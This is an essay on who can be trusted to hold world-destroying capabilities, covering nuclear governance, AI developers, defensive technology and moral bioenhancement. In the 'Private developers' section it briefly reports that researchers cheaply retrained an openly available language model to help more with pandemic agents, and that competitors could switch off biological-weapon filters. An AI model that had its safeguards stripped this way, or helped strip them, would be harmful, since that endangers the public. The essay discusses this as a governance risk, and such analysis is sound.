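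Suppose that 8,000 people would attack if they could, which is Bostrom's figure, that an attack has five steps, and that each attacker has a 5% chance of completing each step. The chance of completing all five is about one in three million, so the expected number of successes among all 8,000 people is 0.0025. Decades without a successful attack would be unsurprising. If new technology then raised the chance at each step to 50%, the expected number would be 250, even if nobody had become more violent. P could therefore be high enough to be disastrous once the steps became easy, even if no attack has succeeded so far.

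### Who ends up with a button

Even a perfect estimate of P for the general public would not give P for the people who hold dangerous capabilities, because they are not a random sample. Aum recruited scientists and bought equipment because it wanted weapons. Someone who wants to destroy the world has a much stronger reason than anyone else to study the right subject, apply for the right job and put up with years of dull work to get access.

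Suppose one person in a million would press the button, and such people are 1,000 times as likely as others to seek a post with access to the weapon. About one applicant in 1,000 would then be willing to press it. Screening that caught 99% of them, and rejected nobody else, would still leave about one in 100,000 among those hired, ten times the share in the population. At that rate, about two of the 180,000 experienced geneticists Sotos counted would press it, compared with an expected 0.18 if they were a random sample of humanity.

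The factor of 1,000 is invented, and selection might work the other way. Long training may deter impulsive people, and a scientist with a career and colleagues has more to lose than a lonely teenager. For most reasons to press, I expect professional holders to be safer than the public, though I have no data to support this. But a professional career is the obvious route to the button for the rare attacker who is patient enough to pursue one.

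Airline pilots may be the closest real equivalent to button holders whose record can be measured. A pilot can kill everyone on board, as the buttons on Cervaise's imaginary airliner could, and airlines select and examine pilots with care. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked the door and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out.

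Pilots have deliberately crashed about half a dozen airliners since 1980, depending on how one counts several disputed cases. If airlines employed an average of 200,000 pilots over the following 40 years, that is roughly one deliberate crash per 1.3 million pilot-years. The comparison with a red button is rough, because most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die and not to have cared who died with them, which is different from wanting to end humanity. Perhaps few of them would have pressed a red button. On the other hand, they had all passed medical checks and worked beside colleagues who could have noticed a problem. Passengers rightly regard a risk of this size as negligible, because each crash destroys only one plane. But if a million people as reliable as airline pilots each held a red button, the median time before someone pressed one would be eleven months.

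## Who should hold destructive power

Even carefully selected people sometimes misuse what they control, so a civilisation with a capability like the red button has to limit who can use it or make using it harmless. Writers have proposed giving it to one world authority, to a few rival states, to experts or citizens, to the private companies that develop it, to everyone, or to no one. Most of them were thinking of nuclear weapons, though the more recent writers often mean AI or engineered diseases.

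### One world authority

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and license less dangerous work. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives.

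Baruch wanted the Authority to own so much partly because ownership makes inspection easier. When a country runs its own plant, an inspector has to work out whether the country is secretly diverting material. If only the Authority may run such plants, any plant run by anyone else is proof of a violation. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because its staff could not detect misuse they did not understand.

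Enforcement was harder. The UN Charter lets each of the five great powers veto punishment, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the rules. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world. This would stop any one country from seizing them all, but it would give many countries a plant or stockpile they could seize.

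The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal within days. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The two governments disagreed mainly about whether disarmament or controls should come first. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet plan would have destroyed them before any serious inspection system existed. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust the other in the meantime.

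The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet delegate still objected to losing the veto. Better drafting might not have won Soviet support. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable.

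The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought even a working inspection system would be too weak. In a December 1947 speech, he accepted that it might stop countries from making bombs in peacetime, but asked what would stop them during a war. The Spectator (1947) reported his answer, a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War* adds that he dismissed a simple ban on making them as "futile". His point about wartime is strong, because a country at war has the most reason to build bombs and the least reason to admit inspectors.

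*Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* (Trainer, 2005) collects Russell's other arguments. Russell compared nuclear weapons to gunpowder. Medieval barons could defy a king from their castles until he had artillery, and after that he rarely had to fire it. Russell was also willing to establish the world government by force, and said in 1945 that he would rather see the United States conquer the world than have several independent great powers continue. Perkins (1994) explains that Russell's support for war was conditional. He hoped that the United States, while it alone had the bomb, could threaten the Soviet Union with war and so get it to accept world government or international control of atomic energy. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, he put his hopes in a stronger United Nations.

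The main danger is that a world authority could become a tyranny that nobody outside it can correct. Russell accepted that it might be oppressive at first, but he argued that national governments had also begun that way. People had progressed from the Pharaohs to the American Constitution in 5,000 years, he reasoned, and they might make the same progress with a world government in the next 5,000.

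His history leaves out how much of that progress depended on outsiders. The American colonists won their independence with French help, and foreign armies removed the Nazis. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian regimes last only if they solve the problem of succession. While free countries exist, a regime must either let its future leaders learn from them, which may make those leaders stop believing in the system, or fall behind. A world government would not face this choice. The Cato Institute also objects that people who dislike a world government cannot emigrate.

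Writing for Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. A nuclear hazard rate of 0.1% a year adds up to a much higher figure, 63% over a thousand years, but Caplan's 5% takes into account all the futures in which no world government ever forms. If the chance of any world government forming is one in five, his figure implies that such a government would have a one in four chance of becoming a lasting tyranny.

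Russell replied that the authority's constitution would give it only the powers it needed to prevent war and would forbid it to interfere with religion, economic systems or domestic politics. He also saw no reason why civilians could not control an international army, since they had kept control of national ones even in Nazi Germany. This is an odd example, because those civilians were Nazis. Trainer points out that Russell himself had warned in 1938 that unchecked organisations, especially the police, tend to acquire independent power.

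Russell's early writing shows why this problem is hard. At the beginning of the First World War, he thought an international council should rely on moral pressure, because if its force consisted of its members' armies, the members might split into coalitions and fight. A year later he preferred a force under the council's direct control. Members without their own armies cannot start a world war, but they also cannot resist a tyrannical council.

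### A few rival states

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that rivalry itself could keep nuclear weapons safe. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start conventional wars because they expect to win, or at least to survive losing. Nuclear weapons make the consequences of a mistake so severe and obvious that even a reckless leader will be careful. A state does not need many of them, because attacking it makes no sense if even two or three warheads might survive and destroy the attacker's cities. Waltz therefore expected a slow spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely.

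Scott Sagan replied that organisations, not states, handle weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched American military records for accidents that deterrence theory gave no reason to expect. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and rang the bell ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had started, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights.

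Sagan also found that safety measures could create new dangers. During the 1960s the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles away. If it had hit the station, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

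Waltz answered that none of these accidents had led to war. He argued that leaders who fear retaliation have every reason to wait and check, and that new nuclear states have small arsenals, which are easier to look after. He and Sagan also disagreed about the 1999 Kargil war, which India and Pakistan fought a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan thought it showed that having the bomb does not stop states from fighting, while Waltz thought it showed that the bomb keeps the fighting small.

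Both were probably right about part of the risk. Fear of retaliation restrains a leader who has accurate information and time to think, but it can't stop a faulty alarm from starting a war unless somebody notices the fault in time. The number of rivals also matters. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and twenty would form 190. If every pair were equally dangerous, the risk in each would have to fall by about four-fifths to keep the total the same. Many pairs, such as Britain and France, are harmless, but Waltz's argument still requires new nuclear states to be much safer than the old ones just for the spread of weapons to do no harm.

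Deterrence also works only for weapons that an attacker might survive using, so it does not protect against a leader willing to press a true red button.

A world of rivals avoids the worst danger of a world authority, because no single tyrant can rule it, but nobody controls its direction. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition can push the world in directions that almost nobody would have chosen, as it did when farming spread. For example, rival states may each build a weapon that all of them wish did not exist. Assadi thinks that a world government, strong cooperation between states or a strong advantage for defence could each in principle prevent such outcomes, and that it is hard to see what else could.

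### Experts or citizens

Whether there is one holder or nine, someone in each government has to make the decisions. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether those decisions should be made democratically or under guardianship, an idea going back to Plato in which a specially qualified few rule without answering to the people. Dahl thought Americans had come close to living under guardianship on nuclear weapons without ever choosing it.

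The case for guardians is that decisions about nuclear weapons need expertise that most voters lack. Nuclear strategy is technical and much of it is secret, and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people.

Dahl answered that the passengers still decide where they want to go. People who delegate a decision to a pilot or a surgeon can usually take it back, but guardians keep their power even if the public no longer wants them to. He also argued that good decisions about nuclear weapons need both technical knowledge and moral judgement, and that experts have no special claim to moral judgement. A government cannot use physics, for example, to work out how many foreign civilians it may kill to save some of its own. Even the technical knowledge is less reliable than a pilot's, because pilots have landed planes many millions of times and nobody has fought a war in which both sides used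 nuclear weapons.

Robert Dahl recognised that ordinary voters often lack the knowledge to judge these questions. He proposed choosing citizens at random, giving them time and expert advice, and having them deliberate on behalf of everyone else. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he suggested assemblies of perhaps a thousand people, who might spend a year on one issue.

The survey in which 56% of Americans preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to a costly invasion is a problem for this proposal. If a random assembly of a thousand people voted in line with public opinion, a majority would favour that strike more than 99.9% of the time. Dahl's assembly is therefore safer than an opinion poll only if a year of study changes people's minds in the right direction. That is plausible, because the survey respondents answered in minutes and had no chance to question what they were told.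 But members of the assembly could also come to accept the assumptions of the experts who brief them.

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that no country can keep nuclear weapons and still govern itself. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Scarry adds that an ordinary war also needs the consent of many soldiers, who can refuse, desert or demand reasons. A president with nuclear weapons can kill millions with the help of very few people and without asking Congress. Scarry concludes that such weapons turn an elected president into something like a monarch.

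Scarry's critics reply that voters choose the president and that Congress could never debate in the ten minutes before enemy missiles land. The second point is correct, but it applies only to retaliation. A country that strikes first chooses when to do it, so its legislature has time to vote. A law that required a vote before any first strike would answer much of her complaint while weakening the deterrent only slightly. It would not satisfy her, because the president could still retaliate alone, and a false alarm can make a first strike look like retaliation.

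Neither Dahl's assembly nor Scarry's Congress would represent most of the people at risk. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If Congress voted for a war that ended humanity, the decision would be democratic within the United States, but the rest of the world would have had no say in it.

### Private developers

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies are building the most capable AI systems, so their executives and engineers are also possible holders of destructive power. Much AI safety research aims to make these systems do what their users want. Nielsen argues that succeeding at this would leave the most important question open, because a perfectly obedient system of enormous power could do terrible damage if it obeyed Vladimir Putin or Aum Shinrikyo. He thinks the amount of power a machine confers matters more than whether someone operates it.

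In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares the search for a safe AI system to an attempt to make matches that cannot start harmful fires. He points out that restrictions on a published model are easy to remove. One group of researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download, though a company that keeps a model on its own computers has more control over it.

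Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) dates to 26 January 2026, he imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in a single data centre. He writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for such power. The holders who worry him most are, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

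Amodei fears an army of drones with too few "fingers on the button". Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. If a handful of officials could direct millions of armed drones, that restraint would disappear. Scarry makes a very similar argument about soldiers, but Amodei concludes that democracies should have these weapons, under close supervision, possibly from outside the executive branch.

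The best case for leaving the capability with its developers is that they understand it better than any regulator does, can respond to a new danger within days, and have no army or police force to impose their will. Amodei reports that Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, although nothing obliges it to, and that these account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. But he says this may not last, because a competitor can save money by switching its filters off, which puts pressure on each firm to do the same. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is adequate for companies with this much power.

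UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises Amodei for treating the commercial race as beyond anyone's control when leaders like him choose to take part in it. This criticism is partly fair. One company could not end the race by dropping out, but a company near the front helps set the pace.

Several decisions that firms made in 2026 show how this arrangement works. In September, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber danger in its own safety rules, and it restricted the full capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The precaution was sensible, but the company itself decided how dangerous the model was and who the testers would be. Later that month, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic.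 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so "self-police" is an accurate term for it in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

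Outside evaluators make it harder for a company to hide a problem. But unless they can publish what they find or stop a release without the company's permission, the company still decides what to do about it.

### Everyone, behind strong defences

All the answers so far require people to trust somebody, but Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make trust unnecessary. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc" (defensive or decentralised acceleration), speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves. His examples include better air filtration, secure software and ways to check whether information is true. A mask protects its wearer whoever released the disease, so nobody has to decide which governments or companies are good. Buterin also thinks places that are easy to defend, such as Switzerland, tend to be freer.

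Nielsen points to fire as a danger that societies have kept under control even though anyone can buy matches. They have done so through measures such as safer building materials, alarms and inspections. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety, or over $900 per person. That is more than six times what Bostrom imagined it would cost per person each year to monitor the whole world. People will evidently pay a lot for protection once they have seen enough fires. Nielsen mentions, half seriously, that laboratory space built to contain dangerous germs costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property.

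Defences can end an outbreak of an infectious disease without preventing every infection. If each patient infects three others on average, the outbreak shrinks once clean air, masks and other measures prevent more than two-thirds of infections. For a disease as contagious as measles, where each patient infects about fifteen others, these measures would have to prevent more than 93%.

It is expensive to put protection in place beforehand, though, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. An infection that doubles every three days would need 33 doublings, or about 99 days, to go from one case to more than eight billion. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect, but there would still be little time to respond. International health planners have the ambitious goal of having a new vaccine ready within 100 days, and people would still have to manufacture and deliver it.

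Amodei expects little from defence in biology because a disease spreads by itself, while detection, treatment and vaccination require many people to organise quickly. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where investment in defence might keep up. He also notes that cheap precautions are missing today. In one test, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied the sequence of the 1918 flu.

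Amodei has another worry about giving everyone access. The few people who can make a plague today have usually trained for years and have careers to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random usually lack the skill and patience. An AI system that coached anybody through the work would give these would-be killers the abilities of the experts. Amodei admits that many of them might still not bother, since the work would take months and they could infect themselves, but he thinks this would be "very flimsy protection to rely on".

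d/acc would not work against a weapon that was impossible to defend against, and Buterin does not claim that it would. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed several stronger measures against AI in case they became necessary. One was to build the chips in large AI computers so that they would stop unless three international bodies all signed a new permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the three bodies could not favour one country, but any of them could pause AI development around the world by refusing to sign. The design is clever, and pausing computers is much less dangerous than ending humanity. Even so, it gives three bodies control of a button, and Buterin had set out to avoid giving anyone that kind of control.

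### No one

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that people should give up some technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics altogether. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he thought these new technologies would let individuals cause destruction using little more than knowledge. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would check that laboratories complied, and scientists would swear an oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction.

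Joy's best precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty banning them. But the treaty is also the best evidence against him, because the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. The treaty had no inspectors, and even inspectors might not have found the programme, because germ research is far easier to hide than a uranium plant.

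Most of the world's governments have endorsed the abolition of nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, owning, using or threatening to use them. It came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear states has joined. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons and landmines. In 1946, Baruch doubted that anyone would trust a treaty that outlawed the bomb without guaranteeing that others would obey. The 2017 treaty leaves its members to name an authority to verify disarmament, so abolition still needs an institution that countries can trust.

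That institution would have to be extremely accurate. If all nine states disarmed and inspectors accounted for 99% of today's 12,187 warheads, about 120 would be missing. A country that secretly kept even ten would be the world's only nuclear power.

Even after a successful inspection, people would still know how to build nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that a dozen countries would keep plans to rebuild them quickly. In any serious crisis, each would race to finish first, and the winner might use its bombs at once to stop the others. Schelling therefore feared that abolition would be less stable than the deterrence it replaced.

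One good reply to the objection that disarmed countries could rebuild their nuclear weapons is that rebuilding takes time. Baruch estimated that it would take about a year for a country that seized a suitable plant. Even if modern countries could do it in a few weeks, leaders would have weeks to talk instead of ten minutes to decide. A satellite false alarm caused by sunlight could not start a nuclear war if there were no missiles to launch in reply.

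The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi give the other reply in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Drawing on interviews with weapon designers, they found that much of the craft had never been written down. Designers learned it by working with older designers and watching tests. If a generation passed without anyone doing this work, some of the knowledge would be lost, and a country that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it. They thought this would be easier than the first time, because everyone would know that it could be done. Their argument also becomes weaker if AI systems learn to coach people through practical work, which is what Amodei fears in biology.

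South Africa shows that a state can give up nuclear weapons. It built six, dismantled them around 1990 and then let inspectors examine the records and sites. But it differed from the United States, Russia and China in that its arsenal was tiny, the threats that had led it to build the bombs were fading, and its white government was about to hand over power.

### Comparing the six answers

A holder can misuse the button without pressing it, by threatening to press it or by using the secrecy and special powers that surround it to dominate other people. The table lists this as abuse short of pressing. Guardians and citizens have separate rows because they differ most on whether anyone can remove them.

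| Who holds it | Wrongful use | Theft of the key | Abuse short of pressing | Removing a bad holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world authority | No rivals to fight, but one bad decision affects everyone | One organisation to guard, with sites in many countries | Very dangerous, since nobody outside can resist | Hardest of all |
| A few rival states | Fear of retaliation restrains leaders but not accidents | Several arsenals, only as safe as the worst guarded | They can threaten states without the weapon | Only from within, though rivals can contain a bad one |
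| Expert guardians | Fewer ignorant mistakes, but experts may share the same error | A small group that is easy to screen | Secrecy makes it hard to notice | Only other guardians can do it |
| Citizens and their representatives | A vote slows a first strike, but the public may approve it | More people know, so more can leak | Voters can punish it at home but may tolerate it abroad | Elections and courts |
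| Private developers | Depends on the customers and staff they choose | A thief can copy software and leave no gap | Great commercial and political influence | Boards, or a government willing to act |
| Everyone, behind defences | Frequent attempts, nearly all of which must fail | Nothing to steal | Small while the defences hold | Unnecessary while the defences hold |
| No one | Impossible until somebody rebuilds | Only knowledge and materials to steal | The first to rebuild could threaten everyone else | Inspectors must find the cheat in time |

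Some of the rows can be combined. Voters could control the arsenal of one of several rival states or elect a world authority, and a state could license a private developer while paying for better air filters. The most suitable combination depends on the capability. Defences are most promising for software and for diseases that masks and clean air can slow, while nobody has a good defence against a large missile attack. Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count, so abolishing them is more realistic than abolishing a disease that someone could make in an ordinary laboratory.

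None of these proposals fully solves the problem in the last column, which is that a holder who is about to lose the button can threaten to press it. This makes late removal extremely dangerous, whether the holder is a world authority or a cornered dictator. Removal is safer when everybody knows the date in advance and the holder does not need to cooperate. For example, at noon on inauguration day, the outgoing American president's nuclear codes stop working and the new president's become valid, wherever they are. This method depends on military officers accepting that the term is over, and a president who has spent four years replacing them with loyalists may find some who do not.

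## What could make a society trustworthy enough

Every arrangement for holding destructive power depends at some point on trustworthy people, such as the officers who must accept that a president's term is over. To judge whether a society can keep producing such people, we need a testable definition of trustworthiness.

### Five requirements

People can trust someone who doesn't deserve it. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that societies should aim for more trustworthiness, not simply more trust. An arrangement for holding a dangerous capability is trustworthy if it meets five requirements:

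| Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Holders judge well | Run surprise drills that include false alarms, and keep a record of the holders' forecasts |
| Holders do not want to press | Interview them, check their pasts and watch how they behave under stress |
| Others can check and remove them | Remove a holder without warning in a drill, and see whether anyone still obeys that person |
| Nobody can easily rob or deceive them | Pay a team to try |
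| Their successors will meet the same requirements | Compare the last several holders, and find out who chose the people who chose them |

The person who posed as an administrator and tricked a LessWrong user on Petrov Day in 2020 carried out the fourth test without permission. The second test is the weakest because nobody can safely find out whether a holder would end the world, and a patient attacker would try hard to pass every interview.

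How trustworthy a society must be depends on the capability it holds and how long it has to stay safe. For a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years, the total risk from everything that can go wrong must be no more than about one in 9,500 per year. Because the risks add up, doing very well on one requirement can't make up for failing another. Even if the button's holder would never misuse it, the society misses this target if thieves have a one in 1,000 chance each year of stealing and pressing it.

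### Why succession matters

Suppose that a new holder takes over every eight years, and that each time there is a 1% chance of choosing someone who presses the button. There are 50 choices in 400 years, so the chance of surviving them all is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

Most organisations would be happy to choose well 99 times out of 100, but here that record leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe over 400 years. For a 90% chance of surviving that long, each choice could have only about one chance in 475 of going wrong.

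Longer terms mean fewer holders need to be chosen. With 20-year terms there would be only 20, and the chance of survival would rise to 82%. But holders can become ill, bitter or deluded during a long term, and a bad one stays longer. Removing bad holders helps more. If colleagues noticed and removed four out of five bad holders before they pressed the button, the chance of survival with eight-year terms would be 90%.

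The 1% chance that a choice goes wrong may also change, because holders and their allies influence who makes the next choice. If each choice were 5% more likely to go wrong than the one before, civilisation would have a 12% chance of surviving the 400 years. If each were 5% less likely to go wrong, the chance would be 83%, and it would stay at about 82% however many more choices followed. A society that gets slightly better at choosing can therefore be much safer in the long run than one that starts well but slowly gets worse.

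### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that better institutions won't be enough, because human nature is unfit for the power people now have. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, restate an argument they first published in 2008. It has five steps:

1. Harming people is easier than benefiting them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many.
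2. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups, whose members knew one another and could affect only their immediate surroundings.
3. Technology has made this mismatch dangerous. By the middle of the twentieth century a few states could destroy the world, and during this century perhaps millions of people will be able to.
4. Moral education works too slowly. People have improved little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with how much their technology has.
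5. People should therefore urgently look for other ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, including biological ones such as drugs, brain stimulation and genetic modification.

In the 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu added that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. They ended with the "Deplorable Word" from C. S. Lewis's children's stories, a curse that kills every living thing except the person who speaks it. They suggested the only solution might be to engineer people who could never say it, or never want to.

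The philosopher John Harris attacks the first step in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He points to a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and to vaccines, which have saved many millions of lives. Persson and Savulescu reply that few people ever get the chance to stop a bomber. Eradicating smallpox took ten years and a programme that reached every country, whereas attackers could start a global epidemic much more quickly by releasing the virus at major airports.

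Harris also argues that if someone can destroy the world instantly with a doomsday machine, somebody else can save it just as quickly by killing that person first. Persson and Savulescu point out that this saves the world only until the next attacker comes along. One person could cause what they call Ultimate Harm, making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but nobody could guarantee that such life will continue.

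For a red button, the first step is sound, but it doesn't follow that people need better dispositions. Persson and Savulescu themselves mention that pilots, doctors and chefs have the power to kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from misusing it. Their conclusion depends on the claim that such measures will fail when the weapons are stronger.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan accept the second step but dispute the fourth. They think culture can extend morality well beyond the small groups in which it evolved, and they compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator. In a rich and secure society, people can learn to care about strangers, so improving living conditions and institutions may work better than drugs. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) that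 hostility to outsiders accounts for only some of our moral limits. People also favour their own children, care more about individuals they can picture than about statistics, and care too little about the distant future, whether or not an enemy is near.

The fall in violence supports Powell and Buchanan's view. In their 2011 paper, Persson and Savulescu quote Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people instead of 100 million if they had been as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. People achieved that twentyfold reduction without changing their biology. But if Powell and Buchanan are right that threats bring hostility back, it will return during wars and shortages, when holders are most likely to consider pressing the button.

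### Would enhanced people be free?

Harris objects to moral enhancement mainly because he thinks goodness requires the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that there would be no virtue in behaving well if a drug made wickedness impossible, and he hopes he would choose freedom over survival.

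*Getting Moral Enhancement Right* argues that moral enhancement need not reduce freedom on either of the usual views of free will. If an act can be free even when earlier causes fully determine it, a person whose kindness came from a drug can be as free as one whose kindness came from a good upbringing. If free choices are not determined by earlier causes, no drug could fully control them. Some people already find cruelty psychologically impossible, and we don't consider them less free because of it.

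I find this convincing as a reply about the enhanced person. Harris's view is also especially hard to accept for the red button, because one person exercising their freedom to fall would kill everyone else. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend on similar grounds an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent them from deciding to commit atrocities. They argue that people would still have extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restrictions.

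However, somebody would have to decide which acts the God Machine should treat as atrocities. A government that could block decisions to commit mass murder could also block decisions to rebel, and one that could alter people's dispositions might make them obedient rather than just. Persson and Savulescu show that good people can be free, but this does not remove the danger of a government with a bad idea of what good people are like.

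Harris also doubts that a treatment could remove only the bad emotions. For example, someone who felt no strong aversion to a person who had tortured their family would be missing part of morality. Persson and Savulescu agree that people need some anger, in proportion to the offence. Removing too much aggression could weaken nuclear deterrence, because enemies may not fear a president who is known to be incapable of mass killing, but this problem doesn't arise with a device that only ends humanity, since nobody needs to threaten to use it.

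### Who would run the programme?

Andersson (2014) raises a more practical problem in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. If people are too morally deficient to handle nuclear weapons or climate change, the same people would have to design, test and govern the enhancement programme. They might choose the wrong traits, exempt themselves or use the treatment against their enemies.

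This problem doesn't rule out the idea. Imperfect parents often raise children who are better than they are, and a programme could improve people gradually, with each generation correcting some of the last one's mistakes. But parents make millions of separate decisions, so their errors vary. A compulsory programme could give everyone the same defect at once, and the people it had changed might be unable to see the defect.

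Persson and Savulescu now call their proposal "cautious". They say biomedical methods are probably one indispensable tool among several, but that it is too early to know how effective they could be. They also admit that developing them may take too long. A small voluntary programme with independent researchers would be much less dangerous than a compulsory one, but less likely to reach the people who most need it.

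### A few exceptions

Persson and Savulescu argue that even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wants to cause great harm, a large population is bound to contain some people who do. Harris replies that even a universal programme of moral enhancement would only reduce malevolence, and that by their reasoning a few remaining malevolent people would be enough to cause great harm.

Suppose 99% of people accept a treatment that works perfectly. If would-be attackers are no more likely to refuse it than anyone else, the risk falls a hundredfold. If half of the would-be attackers refuse, the risk only halves. A compulsory programme would avoid this problem, but it would need an authority able to find and treat everyone on Earth, including people in hiding, and such an authority might be almost as frightening as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon.

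Gibson (2020) argues in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* that the treatment might not have to be universal or compulsory. Bad behaviour can spread from person to person like a virus. If enough people were treated, they might produce a kind of herd immunity and improve the behaviour of untreated people.

This is plausible for crimes that people copy from one another, and it could reduce P somewhat even for people who refuse. But herd immunity limits how far an outbreak spreads after the first case, and a red button does all of its damage the first time someone presses it. Gibson's argument therefore applies much better to weapons that leave survivors.

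A more modest programme would treat only the holders, as a condition of the job. Treating nine leaders and a few thousand officers is far easier than treating eight billion people, and anyone who objected could take other work. This would address the second requirement, that holders do not want to press the button, and perhaps improve their judgement a little. It would not prevent theft, and a later government could drop the condition.

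The evidence that any such treatment would work is very weak. Sparrow, in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, accepts that some drugs alter behaviour and emotions, but says that the science does not support the grand claims made for moral enhancement. A treatment that made people more generous in a laboratory might have no effect on the rare person who wants to kill everybody. A trial could not realistically test for that effect, because it would take millions of person-years to show that the treatment had reduced a one-in-a-million chance.

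Harris adds that wickedness may not be the main danger. Rees warned that a "global village" will have its village idiots, and one who is careless with a deadly virus could kill as many people as a murderer. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous too, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient. Even that claim is too strong, since good defences or institutions might make moral enhancement unnecessary.

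Harris would rather make people cleverer, so that they find cures and other solutions sooner. Nielsen is not persuaded by similar proposals to protect humanity. He thinks greater intelligence could be part of a solution, but it also brings more power, and enhanced people could still discover recipes for ruin.

### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialised in negotiation, tried to change the decision instead of the person making it. In a 1981 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he proposed implanting a capsule containing the nuclear launch code beside the heart of a volunteer, who would follow the president everywhere with a heavy butcher's knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands.

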